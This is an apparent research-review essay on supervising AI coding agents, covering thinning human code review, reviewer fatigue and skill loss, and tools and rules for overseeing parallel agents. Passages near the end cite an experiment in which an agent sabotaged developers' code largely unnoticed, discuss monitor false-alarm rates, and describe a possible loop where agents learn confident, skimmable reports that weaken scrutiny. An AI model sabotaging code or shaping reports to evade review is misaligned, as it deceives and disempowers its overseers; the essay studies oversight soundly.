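The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests.

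The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review went the other way, from about 19% to 84%. These percentages understate the change, because the total was growing at the same time. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
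|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on two thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so the average reviewer commented on only slightly more pull requests. The company's monthly records are consistent with this. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

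Three commented reviews a month can hardly have filled anyone's working hours. Reviewers also had their own code to write, and the company's target was based on merged pull requests, not careful reviews. So the limit was probably how much reviewing people were willing to do on top of their other work, and a different target might have changed that.

Comments are an imperfect measure of how carefully someone reviewed a pull request. A reviewer can read every line, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting, or skim the code and comment on a variable name. Cleaner code from agents is unlikely to explain all of the rise in silent approvals, because AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

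In the same comparison, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than those without the label. People seem to have cut back on reviewing in general.

### Slower for the changes that people still read

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, again compared with others by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so the extra time probably went to waiting or discussion rather than repairs. Some of it may be due to harder tasks, since adjusting for size accounts for only part of a change's difficulty.

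He and colleagues also tracked the slower pull requests across the whole company by measuring the time from first commit (the first saved set of changes) within which 90% had merged. For pull requests with a substantive review, this rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them were skipping substantive review, not because reviewers had caught up.

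Review was a bottleneck for the changes that people commented on. The company relieved it by sending more changes through another route, so that people commented on a smaller share of them. Human review itself got no faster.

### What a steady revert rate can show

At this company, reverts, which undo changes after they have joined the main code, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If thinner review had let through a lot of badly broken code, developers should have been reverting more of it.

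He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Faulty code would explain the extra fixes but not the extra features, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

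Together these results are decent evidence against a sudden loss of quality. But AI review arrived at the same time and may have caught the faults that people used to find, so the data don't show whether the missing human reviews had ever caught much.

Slower harm is harder to rule out. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose a change makes a program send refunds to the wrong account, and nobody notices for six months. By then other code depends on the change, so developers repair it instead of reverting it. The check on follow-up fixes would miss the repair too, because it covered only fixes that the same author opened within two weeks. A security weakness might not show up in either measure until someone exploited it.

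Research on open-source code gives some reason to look at longer periods. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab that followed agents' code after it was merged. People modified it less often than human-written code, but their changes were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. Revert rates also differ between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers reverted pull requests by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as people's. Its data end in July 2025, so they describe much older models.

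Even if the incident rate holds steady, total harm can grow. The software company Honeycomb increased the number of changes it merged on its busiest weekdays from about 30 to 74. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the volume. Each change was about as safe as before, but the engineers on call had many more incidents to handle.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

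If review held back a lot of code, people should be writing far more software than they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents), as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

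| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can make up for a lack of the other, just as extra flour is useless in a recipe without more eggs. The estimate for software was 0.25, which is close to zero, so extra output from one stage adds little to the next without more human effort.

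A simplified version of one stage shows how strict a limit this is. Suppose code and human effort count equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises to 2.5 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.23. Even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. Getting more out of the stage then requires more human effort or a way to need less of it.

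Demirer and colleagues list pull request review as one of the human stages. But review can't explain most of the gap, because the steepest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.5 times as many pull requests, comes before a reviewer would normally see the code. Some of those lines probably replaced earlier attempts or went into experiments that the developer abandoned.

Review could explain some of the fall from 2.5 to 1.3, but so could other things. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one. Testing and deciding what to build also take time. Many public projects have a single developer, who has no colleague to wait for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so review there delayed code far more often than it blocked it.

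Some limits lie outside software production, so faster code review wouldn't ease them. In four large app marketplaces, for example, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps than before but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

### Open-source projects point in both directions

More open-source projects have begun to review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that had received pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026.

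*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review declined in open-source projects for AI research and development. The decline is most concerning among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the group most relevant to supervising many agents. Someone other than the author reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024, but later under 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on the changes they did review.

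These findings can both be true because the first counts projects and the second counts pull requests. A project that reviews one in every hundred agent pull requests no longer counts as merging all of them unreviewed, even though it still merges the other 99 without review. A few very productive contributors can also lower the overall review rate. In the second study, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. So who submitted a change seems to have mattered more than whether AI wrote it.

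Much of the review that does take place involves no person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, but only other agents had reviewed 58% of those, so about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. At most a third of the pull requests written by people had one, so here too the thinning was not specific to agents' work.

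Duma and colleagues warn that code may have been reviewed even if there is no record of it. A developer may read an agent's code closely in their own editor and then merge it without leaving a comment. Counting comments can also overstate how much code people review. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests, and a reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failing test without reading the code.

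Skipping review may be sensible for some changes. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* interprets this as a sign that maintainers choose what to read based on risk. But leaving tests unread is a concern, because people and AI systems both rely on them to show that other code works.

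Much of the work created by other people's agents falls to maintainers, who look after these projects. A newcomer can start an agent in a minute and produce a submission that takes a maintainer an hour to read. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported that pull requests were increasing and that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem.

### More changes than anyone could read

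Some of the most striking figures on review come from companies that sell developer tools and have an interest in how the figures look. *The 80% Threshold* (2026), a blog post, quotes data from Faros AI in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and review time rose by 91%. The post calls this independent research, but Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams. "Review time" is also ambiguous. If it meant the hours reviewers spent on each pull request, their total work would have nearly quadrupled, so it more likely means the time until a review was finished.

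*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools, deliberately reduced human review. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to approve every one. After an AI agent took over 58% of the approvals, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

AI review can also make coverage look better. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company added an AI reviewer. He et al. counted only comments written by people and found that substantive review at their company fell by almost half. Because the two figures measure different things, both changes could happen at the same company at the same time.

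Anthropic merges far more changes than Vercel or Honeycomb. According to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the company merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day "as of September". The September figure looks like a record day rather than an average, because the company's chart, reproduced in a blog post of the same name by Willison (2026), shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also moved to a new review system between May and July, which may have altered what counts as one change.

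Anthropic hasn't said how long these changes are. If they were as long as the median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied, 61 lines, then 17,000 of them would come to about a million lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, the pace at which developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study found more than half of the defects, the number of people who would have to do nothing but read is:

| Changes merged per day | Full-time readers needed |
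|---|---|
| 2,500 (May average) | 95 |
| 17,000 (early September) | 650 |
| 30,401 (9 September) | 1,160 |

A large company could conceivably assign 95 people to review. It could hardly find another 550 who understand the code in three or four months. Skimming at 40 lines a minute would cut the number of reviewers needed in early September to about 54, but they would miss many faults.

Anthropic has largely stopped trying to have people read everything. The team that makes Claude Code works in a separate repository from the one in the chart, and Claude writes about 90% of its code (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who may be the author. A classifier decides whether each change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and changes to some parts of the code always need a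 person.

The team treats reverts and incidents as signs that it has cut human review too far. Between June and September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. If the volume had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. This is the company's own account, and the revert rate fails to capture the same problems here as it does elsewhere.

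At these volumes, a statement that humans control what gets merged may not mean that they read every change. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes that engineers concentrate on directing the work and "owning final approval". A person can own the approval of thousands of changes without reading them, by setting the rules for them and answering for the results.

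Review is also meant to teach people how the code works, which neither reverts nor incidents measure. Osmani and colleagues acknowledge this purpose, but according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also says that nobody has a complete picture of the code in mind. That was probably true of many large programs before AI, but someone had usually written each part by hand and a colleague had often read it, so there was a person to ask when it broke.

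## What does supervising many agents do to the person?

Supervising agents can leave a person tired within a day. Over months or years, it may also weaken the skills they need to check the agents' work. Most of the evidence on tiredness comes from questionnaires, and much of the evidence on lost skill comes from short experiments with students or chatbots.

### How tired people say they are

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for a March 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". The researchers call this "brain fry". They asked whether people had ever felt it and named the cause in the question,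 so the answers don't show how common it is on an ordinary day.

*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. High oversight included reading and interpreting AI-written text, while low oversight included leaving an agent to complete administrative tasks. The extra effort therefore seems to come from checking, so an agent that needs little checking may not add much.

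Respondents felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more. A developer running eight Claude Code sessions is using one tool, so this finding does not imply a limit of three agents.

Among people with brain fry, 34% wanted to quit, compared with 25% of the others. They also reported 39% more major errors, according to The Decoder. A one-time survey can't show whether AI caused any of this, since a badly run workplace could cause both the fatigue and the wish to leave. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores.

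Developers often report both less work and more strain. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these users, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort of tasks. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

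A survey at JetBrains was more favourable. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, report that 51% of technical staff who used coding agents felt the agents had lowered their cognitive load, while 31% felt they had raised it. These ratings were almost unrelated to how many hours people thought they had saved. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

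### What body measurements add

Sensor measurements have so far added little to people's own reports. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, followed 21 developers at the software company SAP for four days in spring 2025. The developers logged each task and rated its mental load out of seven, while a wristband recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature.

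After the researchers adjusted for task type and length, tasks done with AI scored about one point higher than tasks done without it, but the developers may still have used AI for the harder tasks of each type. Of eleven physiological measures, only variation in skin temperature significantly improved the prediction of people's ratings, and it explained 1.4% of the differences in ratings.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that two of ten measures differed between programming with and without AI. Those two, a brain-wave ratio and blinking, suggested that people were less mentally engaged when they used AI. Both studies compare work with AI to work without it, so they don't show what happens when someone adds a second or fifth agent.

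### Hours, switching and responsibility

Someone who supervises agents may be tired because they work longer, switch tasks more often, or have to answer for work they didn't do.

Longer hours seem to be a small part of what supervising agents does to a person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses timestamps of developers' activity at one company. After developers started using AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, the share of activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between their first and last actions of the day grew by about 40 minutes. These increases are probably overstated, because people who produce more leave more timestamps. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers had 13% more active days but opened 59% more pull requests per active day, so most of the extra output came from fuller days.

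Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley saw days fill up in this way at a 200-person US technology company. Ye observed work there for eight months in 2025 and held more than 40 interviews. She told Counts that employees took on work that others would once have done, and sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, and some ran several agents. Nobody had necessarily asked them to do more. The study covered one company, so it can't show how much of this would have happened without AI.

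Ye's interviewees described a sense of momentum while prompting, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. Developers at SAP, by contrast, tended to agree that AI saved mental effort in general, but rated individual AI tasks as more demanding. A supervisor who wants to know how tiring the work is should therefore probably ask both during the day and after it.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding code they hadn't written. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The survey also found that 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

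This worry can continue even when the supervisor isn't switching between agents. A developer could turn off every notification, work on one task for an hour and still wonder what the other three agents were doing. None of these studies varied one of hours, switching and responsibility while keeping the other two constant, so nobody yet knows which is the most tiring.

### Personal reports

Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, said the Berkeley findings matched his own experience at work and called the productivity boost from AI "exhausting". Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, recalls Willison saying in an interview that running four agents until 11 in the morning leaves you wiped out for the day.

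Osmani's own limit is three or four agents, depending on how complex the tasks are. The work tires him partly because he worries that something may be going wrong in a session he hasn't checked for twenty minutes. He also has to remember how much he trusts each agent, and if he loses track, he rereads everything it has produced. He warns that people who exceed their limit may stop reviewing carefully by noon without noticing, because accepting output quickly "feels like productivity".

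Duthu, in contrast, felt less frazzled with a dozen sessions than he had with two. But he admits that he reduced his own effort partly by making his teammates' reviews take more work, so some of the strain may have moved to them. At JetBrains, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material.

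These are personal accounts from people who write publicly about AI tools, and each describes different tasks and agents. They can't establish a typical limit, but they show that the number of agents is a poor measure of strain.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. When machines take over most of a job, the operator still has to monitor them and step in when they fail. Handling those failures is often the hardest part of the job, and the operator now has less practice and knows less about what led up to them.

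Suppose a developer used to fix twenty bugs a month by hand. Agents now fix eighteen, and the developer gets the two they can't fix, which may involve code that agents wrote and the developer never read. Fixing the eighteen easier bugs used to keep the developer familiar with the program, and that familiarity would have helped with the other two.

When one person supervises several agents, each hard case may come from a different project, a further difficulty that a plant operator with one machine doesn't face.

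### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's idea and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to agents have fewer reasons to look for evidence, compare explanations or build up knowledge, so their judgement and skills decline. They then approve work because it comes with a fluent explanation. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident reports that are easy to skim, and people will examine them even less.

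There is good evidence that people understand less of what they delegate. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third program the participants hadn't seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Adjusted time per error found |
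|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot cut programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, and people still understood the result much better than unfamiliar code. For small tasks like these, that trade-off may be worthwhile. But a supervisor who merges an agent's work without reading it is closer to the people in the bottom row, who missed a third of the errors.

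People seem to understand their code less well when they build it with an agent than with a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students who had built a website with a coding agent scored about 59% when asked to identify their own code, compared with 96% for those who had used a chatbot. On questions about what the code was for, the agent group scored 63% and the chatbot group 86%. Smaller studies that Oertel and colleagues review are less clear. One, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding between those who used AI and those who didn't. In another, with 15 people, those who more often checked the AI's work understood the code better.

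Not understanding a particular program is different from losing the ability to understand programs. A developer who doesn't understand a program can fix that by reading the code, as long as they still have the skill and the time.

The evidence on skill is more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse once they no longer had it. The decline occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

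*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a test and still had a smaller advantage a week later. How people use AI seems to matter a great deal, but they usually choose that themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked may already have been weaker at the puzzles.

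*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among programmers who showed stronger signs of AI use, except among those linked to teams for two elite contests. The study suggests that the elite programmers used AI to supplement their practice, while others used it to replace practice.

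There is only indirect evidence that weakened supervisors approve more. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was slightly more common among those who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other work. The strain may have led them to approve the code, or approving it may have made supervision more stressful.

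Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened to any agent. A simpler loop that doesn't involve training already exists. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose team no longer understands its code well enough to trace bugs, so it has AI find and fix them. Once the tests pass, the bug is gone, but the team understands the code no better. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) notes that such gaps in understanding can go unnoticed as long as the software works, but also that people use AI explanations of the code to regain their understanding.

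### What supervisors may gain

Many of these studies lasted an hour or a few weeks and tested people who were learning something new. They provide little evidence about whether a developer with fifteen years' experience will forget how to find a bug. Mitchell and colleagues also cite measurements of weaker brain connectivity in people who used AI, but those came from a study of essay writing that began with 54 people and had only 18 in its last session.

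Supervisors may also develop skills that tests of unaided programming don't measure, such as dividing up a project, writing clear limits for agents or recognising a bad approach early. Agents can broaden people's experience too. When JetBrains staff described work they had done only because they had an agent, 36% of the answers involved an unfamiliar program, language or field. But supervisors are least able to tell whether an agent is right when the work is unfamiliar to them.

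Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents act, while search engines only return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Duthu adjusted in eleven weeks, but he learned to manage more sessions and doesn't claim to have become better at finding faults. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review agents' actions closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

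In the same survey, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Working without one is easier for people who learned to program before agents could. At Mergify, where Duthu works, a new engineer made a daily quiz to learn the code he was already changing with AI, and scored three out of ten.

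## Which tools and working rules let a person supervise more agents?

The ParallelPilot experiment by Long and colleagues is the most direct test of a tool for supervising parallel agents. The researchers designed the tool around the habits of the 14 developers they had interviewed. People using it ran more agents and finished more tasks, but the researchers didn't test whether they could still check the agents' work.

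### The ParallelPilot experiment

ParallelPilot has three parts. In the planning view, an AI model identifies which tasks would edit the same file and which depend on another task's result, then proposes an order and an agent for each. The session log keeps a full record of each agent's work and shorter summaries. The status dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks if the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long.

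Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without it, for up to 20 minutes per app. Half used the tool first. Without it, they could still open several sessions, keep notes and give agents separate working copies. Each app came with six tickets, including two that required changes to the same file and two where one depended on the other.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
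|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The rate of completing tickets rose by 63%. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

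The developers may have run more agents partly because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three. Fifteen of the 16 developers called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work, so people who already have a good system might gain less.

The experiment tested all three parts together, so it can't show which one helped most. Some of the benefit may come from a habit that needs no special tool. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, mainly by asking about file conflicts and the order of tasks.

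Nobody in the study had to review or merge code. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes, but didn't measure how well the developers had verified them. The developers completed about 16 tickets an hour without ParallelPilot and 27 with it. A full-time reviewer who needed 3 minutes per ticket could check 20 an hour, which is enough to keep up with one developer working without the tool but not with one using it.

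Some participants felt they knew the code less well when they used ParallelPilot. Without it, working out what each agent had done was a chore, but it kept them familiar with the details. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Four participants found the output easier to verify with ParallelPilot, three found it easier without, and nine saw no difference.

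A tool can also make each check quicker. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which one person supervised four to six robots searching underground for objects. The team put the map, images and controls on one screen, which cut the time needed to check a robot's report of a possible find from about 90 seconds to about 15. The operator could then check nearly six times as many reports in the same time, so the team had the robots report less certain finds too. The team didn't measure whether the faster checks were as accurate, and a code change takes far more checking than a photo and a location.

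### Which working rules have evidence behind them

Few of the rules people recommend for supervising agents have been tested with AI agents. Most come from other fields or from developers' own experience.

| Rule | Tested with AI agents? | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Start only as much as you can check | No | Queueing theory, air traffic control |
| Keep tasks independent | Partly | Research on robot teams |
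| Keep changes small | No | Studies of human code review |
| Batch questions and reviews | Only the effect of late answers | Research on interruptions |
| Limit how often agents ask | Yes, with simulated users | Research on interruptions |
| Sort work by risk | In use at companies, without a controlled comparison | A queueing model of review |
| Check a random sample | No | Statistics |
| Rotate supervisors and limit shifts | No | Research on vigilance and radiology |

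### Start only as much as you can check

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) advises developers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. Software limits are a poor guide to that number. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code's automated workflows run up to 16 agents at once by default, or fewer on a computer with fewer processors, and users can raise the limit to 256.

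A limit on open tasks works best if a finished task counts as open until someone has checked it. With a limit of five open tasks and three results waiting for review, only two agents can run. When the supervisor falls behind, the limit keeps unreviewed work from piling up, but it leaves some agents idle.

A supervisor can also limit the hours spent reviewing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes this for institutions that review AI output, such as an examining office that allows 100 hours of review a week. Reviewers then never exceed their hours, but any output they don't get to carries over. Preventing a backlog requires a limit on new tasks.

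*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) describes a simulation in which developers can code only in the time left after monitoring agents, reviewing architecture and handling problems that agents pass on to them. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents interact, oversight can reach its limit before people are able to step in.

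### Keep tasks independent and changes small

Adding an agent helps only if there is a task it can start. Long and colleagues illustrate this with five tasks, where two edit the same file and one tests the result of another. Three agents can do them in two rounds. A fourth agent would save no time, because the two remaining tasks have to wait for the first round to finish.

Some evidence from AI agents supports this rule. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks improved the pass rate by 14%, roughly doubled the speed and cut costs by 35%. The study measured the agents' work but not the supervisor's load. Dividing the work also takes time. Developers in the ParallelPilot experiment spent about a quarter of their time planning and separating tasks, whether or not they used the tool.

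Osmani gives isolated jobs to background agents and his full attention to strange bugs and design decisions, because working on several of those at once makes the work on all of them worse.

Small changes are easier to understand, and a reviewer can reject or undo one without losing the rest. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code. At 200 lines an hour, 600 lines take 3 hours to review, whether they arrive as one change or ten. If the reviewer needs 2 minutes to get oriented in each piece, ten pieces add 20 minutes. The reviewer may also miss a fault that appears only when the pieces work together.

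### Batch questions, but ask about the goal early

Answering agents' questions in batches interrupts the supervisor less often but makes the agents wait longer. If four agents each ask three questions in an hour, a supervisor who answers each question as it arrives leaves other work 12 times, while one who answers every half hour leaves it twice. With half-hourly answers, the average wait is 15 minutes if the questions arrive evenly. Osmani recommends the same approach for reviews, checking four agents' work in one sitting instead of interrupting other work to check each one.

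During the delay, an agent that stops and waits loses time, but one that carries on with a wrong guess may waste its work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied the second case by leaving information out of agents' instructions and supplying it partway through the run. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for one set of tasks that used software tools.

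| When the agent got the information | Goal was unclear | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal was nearly as useful 10% of the way through the run as at the start, but had lost most of its value by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about data stay useful until about halfway, though in these tasks most of that benefit was also gone by 30%. Some late answers still helped. In code-repair tasks whose instructions left out a rule, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they learned the rule 90% of the way through, compared with 56% when they never learned it.

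The agents tended to ask questions too late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Newer models may do better. A supervisor can avoid the problem by telling agents to raise any doubts about the goal before they start, when the supervisor still has the assignment fresh in mind and can answer several agents' questions together.

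### Limit how often agents ask

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed number of questions per task. They tested eight AI models on customer-service tasks, with another AI model playing the customer. They measured the demand on the customer's attention by counting the questions and adding a penalty for each one that was hard to read or not worth asking.

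Agents with no limit on questions asked 2.84 per task. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%. Agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but they could do fairly well without asking. The three limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%.

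The right limit on questions depends on the agent. In telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Giving both the same limit would restrict the agent whose questions are more useful. The limit also didn't apply to confirmations that the task's rules required, and a supervisor would want the same exception for dangerous actions.

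### When an agent should interrupt

According to research summarised in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the right moment to interrupt someone with an alert depends on how critical the message is, how long it would otherwise wait, what the person is doing and how disruptive the interruption would be. The paper also cites experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, in which holding notifications until a break between tasks could reduce frustration and speed up reactions.

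Minimising delays for machines can be hard on the people who help them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) examines a rule that sends out a robot when that would reduce delays. The queue of jobs is long at those times, so most of the robot's requests for help reach staff who are already busy. The paper suggests announcing requests in advance, limiting how many each worker receives per hour and choosing staff who are free. A developer who starts extra agents to clear a backlog may have the same problem, with questions arriving at the busiest time.

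Too many false alarms also make real ones easier to dismiss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. The supervisor gets about 59 alerts, of which nine are real. Even a correct warning may not prevent someone from approving a harmful action. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers, in which 94% failed to notice an agent sabotaging their code. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

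In 12 interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), people who use agents daily said they preferred quiet cues to pop-ups. The researchers then tested a side panel that showed the agent's decisions while people waited for the agent. The 16 participants spent less time switching away, but their mental workload rose, partly because they had to interpret the panel's suggestions.

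An agent may not need to ask at all. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) has robots decide whether to join the operator's queue or carry on alone. For coding agents, these findings suggest a policy like this:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Harm is under way or will start before the supervisor next looks | Interrupt at once |
| The goal is unclear | Ask before starting |
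| The next action would be hard to undo | Stop and wait for the next batch |
| A minor choice is easy to change later | Choose, and note the choice for review |
| The task is finished | Update the overview screen |

An agent that stops to ask before deleting a database can usually wait half an hour for an answer, but one that discovers customers' data is leaking should interrupt its supervisor, even if it didn't cause the leak.

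### Sort by risk, then check a random sample

A supervisor with 5 hours to check 100 changes could spend 3 minutes on each. Alternatively, they could spend 20 minutes on each of the ten riskiest changes and 10 minutes on each of ten others, leaving 80 unread.

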